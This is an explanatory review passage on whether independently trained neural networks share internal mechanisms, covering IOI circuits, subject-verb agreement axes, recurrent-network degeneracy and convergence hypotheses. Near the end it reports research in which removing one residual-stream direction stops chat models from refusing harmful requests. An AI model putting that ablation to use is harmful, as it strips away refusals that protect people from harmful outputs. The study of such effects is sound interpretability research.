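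A large core makes the rotations less informative. The 53 averages can span at most 52 dimensions once their overall mean is zero. If they fill all 52, some linear operator will take each average to the next, and its eigenvalues will be rotations by multiples of 1/53 of a turn. This holds even for a network that has memorized an arbitrary vector for each answer. For such a network, the linear fit would fail in a core of 10 or 18 dimensions. It would also fail Schiffman's test, in which the operator must predict transitions between answers left out of the fit.

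The operator can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because they differ in how the scores depend on the distance between the two inputs, and averaging over all sums with the same answer removes that information. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* proposes another invariant for these networks, the shape of the surface their activations lie on.

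### One axis for subject-verb agreement

Schiffman then applied the method to six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion weights. Each of the 1,200 prompts put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets". Schiffman studied the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was".

In every model the core was a single axis in a late layer. Besides keeping or removing it, Schiffman flipped the activations to the other side of their mean $\mu$ along the axis $q$:

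$$\tilde{h} = h - 2\left[(h-\mu)^\top q\right] q$$

The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a model favors plural verbs more after a randomly chosen plural subject than after a randomly chosen singular one.

| Model | Layer of the axis | Unchanged | Only the axis | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
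| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

With the axis removed, the models scored well below 0.5, probably because the intervening noun still influenced the verb and always favored the wrong form. That would also explain why the models did better with only the axis kept than with nothing removed.

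Flipping the axis while the models wrote longer texts made them produce phrases like "all men is created equal". The models also made errors with verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the axis, such as "has" and "have", so the axis represents grammatical number more generally.

To compare models, Schiffman measured where each prompt falls on each model's axis. These positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and at 0.62 to 0.94 between families. But if two models separate singular from plural subjects, their positions will correlate even if they share nothing else. For example, if each model's positions correlate at 0.9 with whether the subject is singular or plural, and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

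Schiffman's controls include this comparison, which we can approximate from the table. With only the axis, Qwen and Gemma score 0.95 and 0.98. If the positions in each group follow a bell curve, those scores correspond to correlations of about 0.76 and 0.82 with the subject's number. If the models agreed only about singular and plural, the correlation between them would then be about 0.62. The reported rank correlation is 0.93, so they seem to agree about something more, perhaps because they find the same sentences difficult. They could still identify the subject in different ways.

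The axis appears so close to the output that it may reflect the result of the computation more than its steps. In Yao and colleagues' study, the heads that carried the subject's number to the verb changed during training while the agreement gap stayed about the same. Such an axis could also stay the same while the heads changed.

### Two sites for IOI

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a stronger test because Schiffman looked for cores at two places. One was the second mention of the repeated name (such as "John"), 25% to 50% of the way through the layers. The other was the last word of the prompt, 72% to 88% of the way through. The prompts in each pair differed only in which of two names they repeated.

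The cores at the two sites together had between 16 and 143 dimensions, 2% to 5% of the model's width. Keeping only the cores preserved the behavior, removing both brought it close to chance, and flipping either one reversed the answer. The number of dimensions had no natural cutoff, so Schiffman chose the smallest cores that passed these tests. On new sentences, removing the cores disrupted the behavior less, particularly in the three largest models, which kept an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69.

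Schiffman then fitted an operator $A$ that uses the difference between paired prompts at the repeated name to predict their difference at the last word. To test $A$ causally, Schiffman replaced the core at the repeated name with the partner prompt's core, measured the resulting change at the last word, and checked how much of it $A$ predicted.

Schiffman tested another model's operator by translating the first core into that model's coordinates with a fitted linear map, applying the operator, and translating the result back.

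| Model | Core dimensions (repeated name + last word) | Change explained by own operator | Change explained by other models' operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14 + 2 | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12 + 37 | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Large | 24 + 38 | 74% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 + 35 | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64 + 79 | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60 + 48 | 79% | 51% |

When Schiffman shuffled the data used to fit the translation, the transferred operators explained almost nothing. With the data unshuffled, they removed 49% of the error left by the best single fixed direction, compared with 69% for a model's own operator. Any model that solves IOI has to represent whether the answer is the first or the second name, but one direction would be enough for that, so the transferred operators capture something more. Some of it may still be unavoidable, because a model also has to output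 the particular name.

The translation also accounts for much of the transfer. If linear maps align two models' cores at both sites, and a linear operator connects the sites in each model, the operators will largely transfer. Successful transfer would not show whether the models use the same heads or the same intermediate steps between the two sites.

An experiment on the repeated name provides more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. Schiffman changed two signals at the repeated name, its identity and a general signal for whether it was the first or second name mentioned. Changing both reversed the answer in all six models, with an AUROC below 0.03, but changing only one did not do so reliably. If a model used only one signal, changing that signal would have been enough. The task can be solved without using both, so their use in all six models is a real similarity, though the effect of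 each signal alone varied widely.

In another check, Schiffman used cores from the last word alone, removed everything in them that the task's variables and the sentence template could predict, and compared the remainder across models. The three leading correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 for shuffled prompts. The models evidently share some information about individual prompts beyond what defines the task, but that information could again be how difficult each prompt is.

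### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so they make a sample by changing parts of each model that don't matter for the task. They call the resulting score congruity:

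1. Make two variants of model 1 and two of model 2.
2. Take one variant of model 1 and measure how well a linear map can convert between its activations and those of the other variant of model 1. Do the same with a variant of model 2. Count one point if the variant of model 1 is at least as close.
3. Repeat step 2 with the models' roles exchanged.
4. Do all this $n$ times and add up the points $s$.

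$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so about half of the $2n$ comparisons give a point, and both $s/n$ and the score are near 1. If each variant is always closer to its own model, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. With $n = 10$ and $s = 13$, the score is 0.7.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on the six hand-built solutions for checking a list of ten numbers. One solution sorts the list and checks that neighboring numbers always differ by the same amount, while another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers and looks for duplicates. They trained variants to keep the original's internal steps, with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Variants of the same solution still scored high with each other, while sorting solutions compared with counting solutions scored almost 0.

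For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium with several sizes of Pythia. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside its known IOI circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. Across 200 sentences, average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. Earlier circuit studies had likewise found one circuit in the two GPT-2 models and a somewhat different one in Pythia. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M each had higher congruity than expected with one of the GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva suggest that these pairs may have similar name-mover heads.

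The calibration doesn't fully apply to this result. In the list task, variants of one solution could have completely different architectures and weights, while in IOI they were the same model with some unimportant heads altered. The IOI variants therefore resemble each other more than they resemble a model trained on other text. The high scores within families show that separate training doesn't by itself produce a low score, but the models in each family also have similar training data and architecture. The test would be more convincing if GPT-2 and Pythia scored high together on a task they are known to do in the same way.

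Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech and got a congruity of 0.48. That is much higher than the score for the same task in two model families, which suggests that the score partly measures whether the activations come from the same family. The setups differed, though, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar representations can show. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the error left by the best linear maps between two models' representations, and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between the sets of networks that implement their interpretations. Under certain assumptions,

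$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e'$$

where $e$ and $e'$ collect approximation errors and $L$ measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can change its representations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much networks with the same interpretation can differ. If they can differ a lot, even identical representations are weak evidence that two models share an interpretation.

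The choice of variants also sets the level of detail. Without a fixed level, any two models with the same behavior would count as equivalent. This is because we could build a third model that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, and both originals would be valid descriptions of it.

### Whether the IOI results conflict

Schiffman concludes that six models share a computation for IOI, while Sun and Toneva find that two families differ. But they mostly tested different models. Schiffman tested three sizes of GPT-2 plus Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and Sun and Toneva tested two sizes of GPT-2 and several of Pythia. The only models in both studies are GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and both studies find them similar.

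The standards also differ. Schiffman tests whether another model's operator predicts much better than a shuffled one, and it clearly does, at 60% on average compared with almost 0%. Sun and Toneva test whether two models are as close to each other as each is to its own variants. By a standard like that, most of Schiffman's models would count as different, because in five of the six, the model's own operator explained more than the transferred ones.

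Schiffman also compares only the few dimensions that affect the choice between two names. Sun and Toneva compare larger parts of the activations, which can differ even between models that do the task the same way. Some differences between the families may still be related to the task, since the earlier studies found different circuits in them. But two models with different circuits could still have similar operators between the repeated name and the last word.

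The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that both hold for the same pair of models. Researchers could extract cores from Pythia and test whether GPT-2's operators transfer to those cores as well as they do to Llama's or Qwen's. They could also calculate congruity from the core coordinates alone. If GPT-2 and Pythia then scored high, the original 0.13 would mostly reflect activity outside the cores. If the score stayed low and the operators transferred poorly, the two families would differ in how they do the task.

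## What makes independently trained networks more alike

GPT-2 and Pythia differ in too many ways to show what makes two networks more or less alike. Researchers would learn more by changing one factor at a time and training many networks at each setting. That costs too much with language models, so most of this work uses small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at every step:

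$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits. They usually analyze a single trained network, so they also need to know whether analyzing another one would have led to the same conclusion.

### One solution or several

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks with different architectures, sizes and seeds on each of three tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network has three inputs that occasionally send a pulse of +1 or −1, and it must keep outputting the value of the latest pulse on each, so there are 2³ = 8 possible answers. The networks typically stored each answer as a stable fixed point, a state that the network stays in until a new pulse arrives and returns to after a small disturbance.

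The researchers first compared the networks' activity with SVCCA, the measure that Lan and colleagues applied to SAE features, and the scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. The researchers then drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows showing the probability that activity starting near one point ends up at another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The comparison left out the networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10% of the networks, so the real agreement is a little lower.

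Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety. In one of their tasks, two pulses arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must produce a third pulse after the same interval. Some networks start a countdown from 50 at the first pulse and jump back to an earlier point in it at the second. If the second pulse comes too late, these networks respond before it arrives. Other networks move around a loop of states while they wait. Both kinds do well on the intervals they were trained on but fail differently on longer ones. Turner and colleagues sorted 400 networks by how they respond to pulses, and four types covered 93% of them.

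The choice of task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Turner and colleagues suspect that networks vary less when a task requires an informative output at every step, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues' tasks do, than when it requires one only at the end. When they trained networks on one of the earlier study's tasks, which was to keep a running total of one of two noisy inputs, the networks differed only in degree.

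### Measuring the spread

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks to study what controls this variety, with 50 networks for each combination of task and settings. Each network learned one of four tasks: the flip-flop task, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves of a given frequency, or tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after a network's error fell below a threshold for its task, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well.

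The researchers measured how much the 50 networks differed at three levels. For behavior, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in the comparison task) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. A low value means the networks did about equally well, though they could still have made different mistakes.

For dynamics, they used a method called Dynamical Similarity Analysis. It fits a linear operator $A$ to each network that predicts the next state from recent ones, much as Schiffman did for the cores of transformers. The distance between networks $x$ and $y$ is

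$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. This is stricter than comparing eigenvalues. The two matrices shown earlier, which share the eigenvalues 2 and 3, are about 2.6 apart, because the change of coordinates that connects them also stretches the space. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues split the activity of single networks in half and compared the halves. Those distances were roughly a tenth of the distances between networks, so the differences between networks are not just noise.

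For weights, they compared the matrices that connect the hidden units to each other, after finding the renumbering $P$ that brings them closest:

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_{P} \lVert W_1 - P^\top W_2 P \rVert_F$$

### What reduced it

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
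| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Structural regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mainly by adding independent copies of the same problem, such as a flip-flop task with 32 inputs instead of three. In the comparison task, they also tried lengthening the delay and adding a second output for the size of the difference between the pulses. Both changes had the same effects as adding copies.

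Feature learning means that a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying mostly on the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues controlled it by dividing the network's output by a number $\gamma$. With a larger $\gamma$, the network has to change more internally to produce the same output. Strong feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task, but their errors varied more on trials longer than those in training. The average error on those longer trials also rose in three of the four tasks. The researchers suspect overfitting.

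Larger networks were more alike at all three levels at constant $\gamma$. This generally held in ordinary training too, except where a wider network learned less stably and did less feature learning, which can make its dynamics vary more. Structural regularization was a training penalty that pushed many weights to zero or reduced the weight matrix to a few dominant patterns.

The results for weights are harder to interpret than the others. The measure isn't adjusted for the size of the weights, so doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, and a penalty on weights shrinks them, so task difficulty and the penalty could both change the distance without changing how closely the networks match. Comparisons between networks of different sizes have another problem, because Huang and colleagues divided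 the distance by the number of weights. If the typical difference between two weights stays the same, doubling the number of units quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the distance, so the score would halve even if the weights matched no better.

The measure would also count two networks as different if they differed only by certain sign flips. These networks use tanh, and $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so flipping the sign of everything going into and out of a unit doesn't change the network's output.

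Making the sine-wave task harder had the same effect on dynamics in a network with a different architecture, and all four factors had the same effects on dynamics when the task was to predict a chaotic system. In a summary of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use harder tasks, larger networks or regularization.

### Why harder tasks should leave fewer solutions

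Huang and colleagues think their results support Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and the more alike those networks will be. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, a network that can remember 32 bits can also remember three, so the 32-bit task can't have more solutions than the three-bit task.

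However, having fewer solutions does not necessarily make them more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Two different solutions are then 3.7 apart on average. If only 1 and 10 also solve a harder task, its solutions are 9 apart. The second half of the principle therefore needs evidence. Huang and colleagues support it with their finding that small networks trained on harder tasks have more similar dynamics. They also found that the networks' weights were less similar, though this may partly be due to how they measured similarity.

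Networks could also be similar because of the training method rather than the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, including the flip-flop, with different seeds and scales of starting weights. The networks settled on essentially one solution per task. The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that could predict the first solution's activity. They exempted the part of the activity that drives the output, which any network needs to do the task.

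The penalized networks still learned the tasks but solved them differently. In a task that required remembering an angle, the ordinary networks held the angle in a fixed pattern of activity, while a penalized network held it in a pattern that kept rotating. The penalized networks usually did slightly worse under training conditions, but this one did better than the ordinary networks when the input was noisy and the delay was long.

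Agreement among forty networks is therefore weak evidence that a task has only one solution. An interpretation may transfer well between networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds, because the recipe favors a simple solution, and then fail on a network trained differently. Qian and Pehlevan tested only simple tasks, and harder ones may have fewer alternative solutions.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for layered networks. Suppose that linear maps (with an offset) convert one network's activity exactly into another's at two successive layers. If the first of these layers has $d$ units and the task can't be done without using the nonlinearity of at least $m$ of them, then

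$$\text{share of units with an exact counterpart} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

If each network had 1,000 units and the task required 600, at least 60% of the units would match one to one, apart from scaling. A unit that outputs $\max(0, z)$ has a kink at $z = 0$, and a linear map can't move or remove it. If the two networks had their kinks in different places, their next layers could not match.

A second theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them match at a late layer, they must also match at the earlier ones, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions to hard tasks are probably inevitable, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown whether real networks are minimal or whether training tends to produce the exceptions.

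Real networks also match only approximately, and the possible mismatch grows with each layer back from the end. If it can double at every layer, a small mismatch at the end could be about a thousand times larger ten layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated how fast it can grow in actual architectures.

They extend the theory to transformers, where they expect matching units among the MLP neurons but not among the coordinates of the residual stream. The expectation about the residual stream fits what we know about rotations. The expectation about neurons is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that only 1% to 4% of GPT-2's neurons had a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. GPT-2 may be far from minimal, or the models trained from different seeds may match too loosely in behavior for the theorems to guarantee much.

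### Whether larger models converge

Contravariance concerns networks that do the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose more broadly that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that they converge more as they get larger and better. If they are right, a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text would represent the world in similar ways, because pictures and text describe the same world.

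As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. One way is to find a captioned picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. If three of the ten match, the picture scores 0.3. The models don't need to have the same number of dimensions, and rotating either space doesn't change the score.

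Some later evidence also suggests convergence. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 comparison by Wolfram and Schein of several dozen language models, in which layers at the same relative depth tended to arrange texts similarly. But two studies from 2026 suggest that the convergence is weaker than the hypothesis implies. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects the similarity scores for the similarity expected by chance. After correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of items no longer rises with model size, but the models still tend to place the same items near each other.

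*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also compares how similar each pair of shared neighbors is in one model with how similar it is in the other. With a generous tolerance for differences, the alignment score keeps about 84% of its original value, and larger vision models generally align better. As the tolerance shrinks, the alignment weakens. Larger models seem more alike in which items they represent as similar, but less clearly so in how similar they represent those items to be.

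Even this agreement may have a cause other than size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that shared phenomena have become more common as deep learning "has scaled up and converged on best practices". If developers of large models increasingly use similar methods, that could make their models more alike. Huang and colleagues could separate the effect of size from the effects of other training choices because they trained every network themselves.

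Philosophers have raised a different objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which defends a narrower claim about similar structure in different models, argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. For example, a direction for dogs in one model and a direction for dogs or wolves in another would behave identically on a set of pictures without wolves. Olah and colleagues had the same worry about detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies.

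### Similar representations, different mechanisms

Even a perfect match between representations would not show that two networks work alike. Two recurrent networks could hold a number in memory with exactly the same activity but respond differently to a small disturbance. The first might return to the original number, while the second stays wherever the disturbance left it. A small intervention would reveal this difference, which can't be found by comparing their undisturbed activity.

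In the studies of recurrent networks, similarity in representations did not always match similarity in computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' networks had different geometry but similar fixed points. In the running-total task, SVCCA could rate a trained network as more similar to an untrained one, which can't do the task, than to another trained network with a different activation function. When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis with SVCCA, the factors that reliably made dynamics more alike had no consistent effect on the similarity of representations.

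The evidence that larger models converge therefore doesn't yet show that their circuits do. Trott found that previous-token heads form at about the same time in Pythia models of different sizes, but this doesn't show whether the finished circuits vary less between seeds in the larger ones. Researchers could test that by repeating the interventions He and colleagues ran on all ten seeds of Pythia-160M, this time using all ten seeds of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. If size affects transformers as it affected recurrent networks, the success rate of the best single head should vary less between seeds in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-70M.

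## What degeneracy implies for general claims about mechanism

Harder tasks may leave networks with fewer possible mechanisms, but nobody knows how few remain for a language model. This matters to anyone who wants to generalize from a single network, because of the following argument:

1. Networks with the same behavior can have different mechanisms.
2. Training actually produces many of these mechanisms.
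3. The claim is about something that differs between them.
4. Therefore, finding it in one network does not by itself show that other networks have it.

A general claim about mechanism may be true of every network, but researchers have to examine more than one network to find out.

### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. He and colleagues built one network of four units connected in loops and another whose units form a simple chain. After a set delay, the two networks have the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output tests at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

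Degeneracy alone is no reason to doubt a general claim about mechanism. If training always produced the looped network, a finding from one trained network would hold for the rest, even though a chain would work too. Biology has the same gap between the mechanisms that would work and the ones that actually arise. *Degeneracy in the emergence of spike-triggered average of hippocampal pyramidal neurons* used a random search to find different combinations of ion channels that give model neurons similar responses, but such a search can't show how real neurons arrive at their combinations. Membrane conductances could also differ between leeches, but the model in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* reproduced the outputs of six animals with a single set of conductances.

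We therefore need to know how much separately trained networks actually differ. One simple measure is how often two runs match. If $n_i$ of $N$ runs have variant $i$ of some property, then

$$\text{chance that two runs match} = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

By this measure, two of the ten Pythia-160M runs need the same number of heads for IOI 22% of the time (20/90), or 29% if the search missed a sufficient set of three heads in the original run. He et al. also trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Two of these networks need the same number of units 50% of the time.

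Other properties vary much less. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia-14M works out the meaning of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every seed, but the layer containing the most important heads varied, a pattern they likened to Prinz and colleagues' model circuits. So how much variety training produces depends on the property.

### Claims that escape the argument

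One network is enough to show that training can produce a particular mechanism, such as the pizza algorithm. One counterexample is also enough to refute a claim about all networks.

Claims about the limits of an architecture can also hold for every seed. For example, one-layer transformers don't form induction heads, whatever their starting weights. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer network with one head can't solve a symbolic version of IOI, while one with two heads solves it perfectly. One of the two heads adds up information about the names and the other suppresses wrong answers. The one-head network should fail in every run if the architecture is the cause, but perhaps not if the training method is.

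Researchers can also make claims about what the runs have in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a description of an unstable SAE feature may not apply to another run. A claim about the subspace that such features share across seeds is more likely to apply. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue that if the neurons involved in a task keep changing, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, and researchers should look for one that stays the same. Researchers usually can't tell which level that is from a single network.

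Finally, a claim can describe how the mechanism varies across runs. For example, "One head is enough in two of ten runs of Pythia-160M" remains true however different the runs are. Such a claim takes many runs to establish, and it gives only a rough estimate of how likely one head is to be enough in the next run.

### One case or a population

Trott contrasts idiographic research, which describes individual cases, with nomothetic research, which looks for generalizations. A list of head numbers is a good result for mapping one model but almost useless as a generalization. Trott thinks most interpretability research aims to generalize, since the field has long hoped to find universal circuits.

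*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classified 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit could produce the behavior, while a patching experiment shows only that changing this one changes the output. The figure is rough because language models classified the claims, and eight models given the same instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%. The study measured how claims were worded, not whether the findings were wrong.

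Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that ends with the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)". Their example is a claim about English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which would not cover other languages, larger models or different tasks. Biderman and colleagues mention a similar convention in language research, the Bender Rule, that researchers should name the languages they studied. Circuit papers could as easily state how many training runs they studied.

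### Objections

Even if many mechanisms are possible, training may find only a few of them, as it did with the recurrent networks that settled on essentially one solution per task. Where this is true, one network is a good guide to others trained with the same recipe. But researchers can only find this out by comparing training runs, and the answer may not hold for every ability. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that when models are only just able to learn something, random variation can split them into clusters that generalize differently and have different internal mechanisms.

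Another objection is that a company may need to understand only the model it has deployed. All copies of that model have the same weights, so a correct account of one copy is correct for the others. In that case the argument from degeneracy doesn't apply, although the account still has to hold for untested inputs.

The objection also applies to some models descended from the original. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), researchers trained the same body of a small transformer three times, changing the starting word embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. When the body started with random weights, the three resulting models had no induction heads in common. When the body was already trained on English text, their sets of induction heads had a Jaccard index of 0.83 to 0.87, and the shared heads were exactly those in the original body. A circuit map may therefore remain accurate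 through a good deal of further training, but it stops being useful when a developer trains the next model from scratch.

Automated tools could make even that loss unimportant. He and colleagues tested whether removing one direction from the residual stream stops chat models from refusing harmful requests. In each of five models, 120 to 200 queries were enough to certify that some direction does this more than 90% of the time. The models had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, and with the direction removed they refused at most 1.4%. When a test needs so few queries, there is little reason to rely on results from another model. Finding the candidates takes more work. For their claims about circuits, the search and pilot tests took about 8 million interventions on stored activations, while the certificates took 340,000 live queries.

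Rerunning a tool may not settle broader questions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether circuit analysis could supply the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale analyzed IOI in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, and summarized each resulting circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and pairs of these statements disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

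Some of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When size was removed from the statement and held constant, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The mix of settings was also uneven, with one of the four evaluation measures accounting for 52% of the surviving combinations. Even so, two careful analysts could file contradictory reports about the same model. Automation makes such reports easier to produce but not more consistent.

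AI agents that do interpretability research may already know the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a model's response that lists well-known IOI heads in GPT-2 small, such as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The response adds that head indices can "vary slightly" across runs, but they can vary much more than that. An agent that relied on memory might do well on GPT-2 small and fail on a retrained version, so retrained models would make a useful test.

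Trott answers the automation objection by arguing that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of all the results. Developers also need such a theory because no tool can analyze a model that doesn't exist yet, and anyone planning a safety method for next year's model has to assume something about its mechanisms. Automated analysis would help researchers find out which assumptions are safe by letting them compare hundreds of training runs.

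### How far the analogy with animals goes

Networks are far easier to study than crabs. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) emphasizes that researchers can freely observe and edit them. Everyone can also study the same model, according to Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers at different institutions know that unit 447 in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars, while a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron can't share it with other laboratories.

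This advantage makes variation easier to overlook. Neuroscientists need a new crab for each experiment, so they could hardly avoid noticing that crabs differ, whereas interpretability researchers can study GPT-2 small for years without learning whether it is typical. But interpretability researchers can train new networks whenever they can afford to, and change only one factor at a time.

We might expect networks to vary more than crabs because attention heads start training without roles, whereas pyloric neurons have reliable ones, as *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* notes. But networks could also vary less, since two runs of one recipe learn from the same text for the same number of steps, while wild crabs have different histories.

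Animals also keep regulating themselves. Alonso, Rue and Marder (2023), in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage*, point out that human neurons can live for decades, while the proteins that control their activity last only hours, days or weeks. Their model neuron adjusts its channels when its activity strays too far from a target. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, describes each animal as having found its own "good enough" solution at any moment in its life. A trained network keeps the same weights until someone trains it again, so a map of its circuits doesn't go out of date in this way.

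*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that ordinary artificial networks lack true inheritance and developmental constraints, so the comparative methods of evolutionary neuroscience would need substantial changes. However, the models that kept their predecessor's induction heads show something like inheritance. The crab results are a good reason to check whether networks with the same behavior differ internally, but we can only learn how much they differ by studying the networks themselves.

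### Studying a population of networks

The most basic lesson from neuroscience is to study several individuals. If all $n$ runs in a random sample have some property, the largest share of exceptions compatible with this at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every training run examined shows the same mechanism, the share of all runs that lack it could still be as high as 95% after one run, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 6% after fifty, at 95% confidence. Studying a single network therefore rules out very little, unless we have some other reason to expect the runs to be alike.

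Researchers should analyze each training run separately before combining the results. Suppose only head 9.9 copies the name in one run and only head 10.0 copies it in another. Averaging each head's importance would suggest a circuit of two heads, which neither model has. *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* (2025) raises a similar concern about comparing groups of patients, since people with the same symptoms may have different brain activity. Combining repeated analyses of one model is safer because the components are the same each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most repeated searches select. They also warn against leaving all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components in place when testing it, because doing so raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

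Models that behave alike on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose one model excludes the name just before "gave", while another selects the name that occurs only once. Both complete the usual IOI sentences correctly. But given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary waited outside and John gave a drink to", the first should still favor "Mary", while the second has no name to select because both occur twice. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) recommends similar tests for movement, such as taking commands that produce the same movement and replaying them while the limb carries a load. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict the results of such tests, including when a model will fail.

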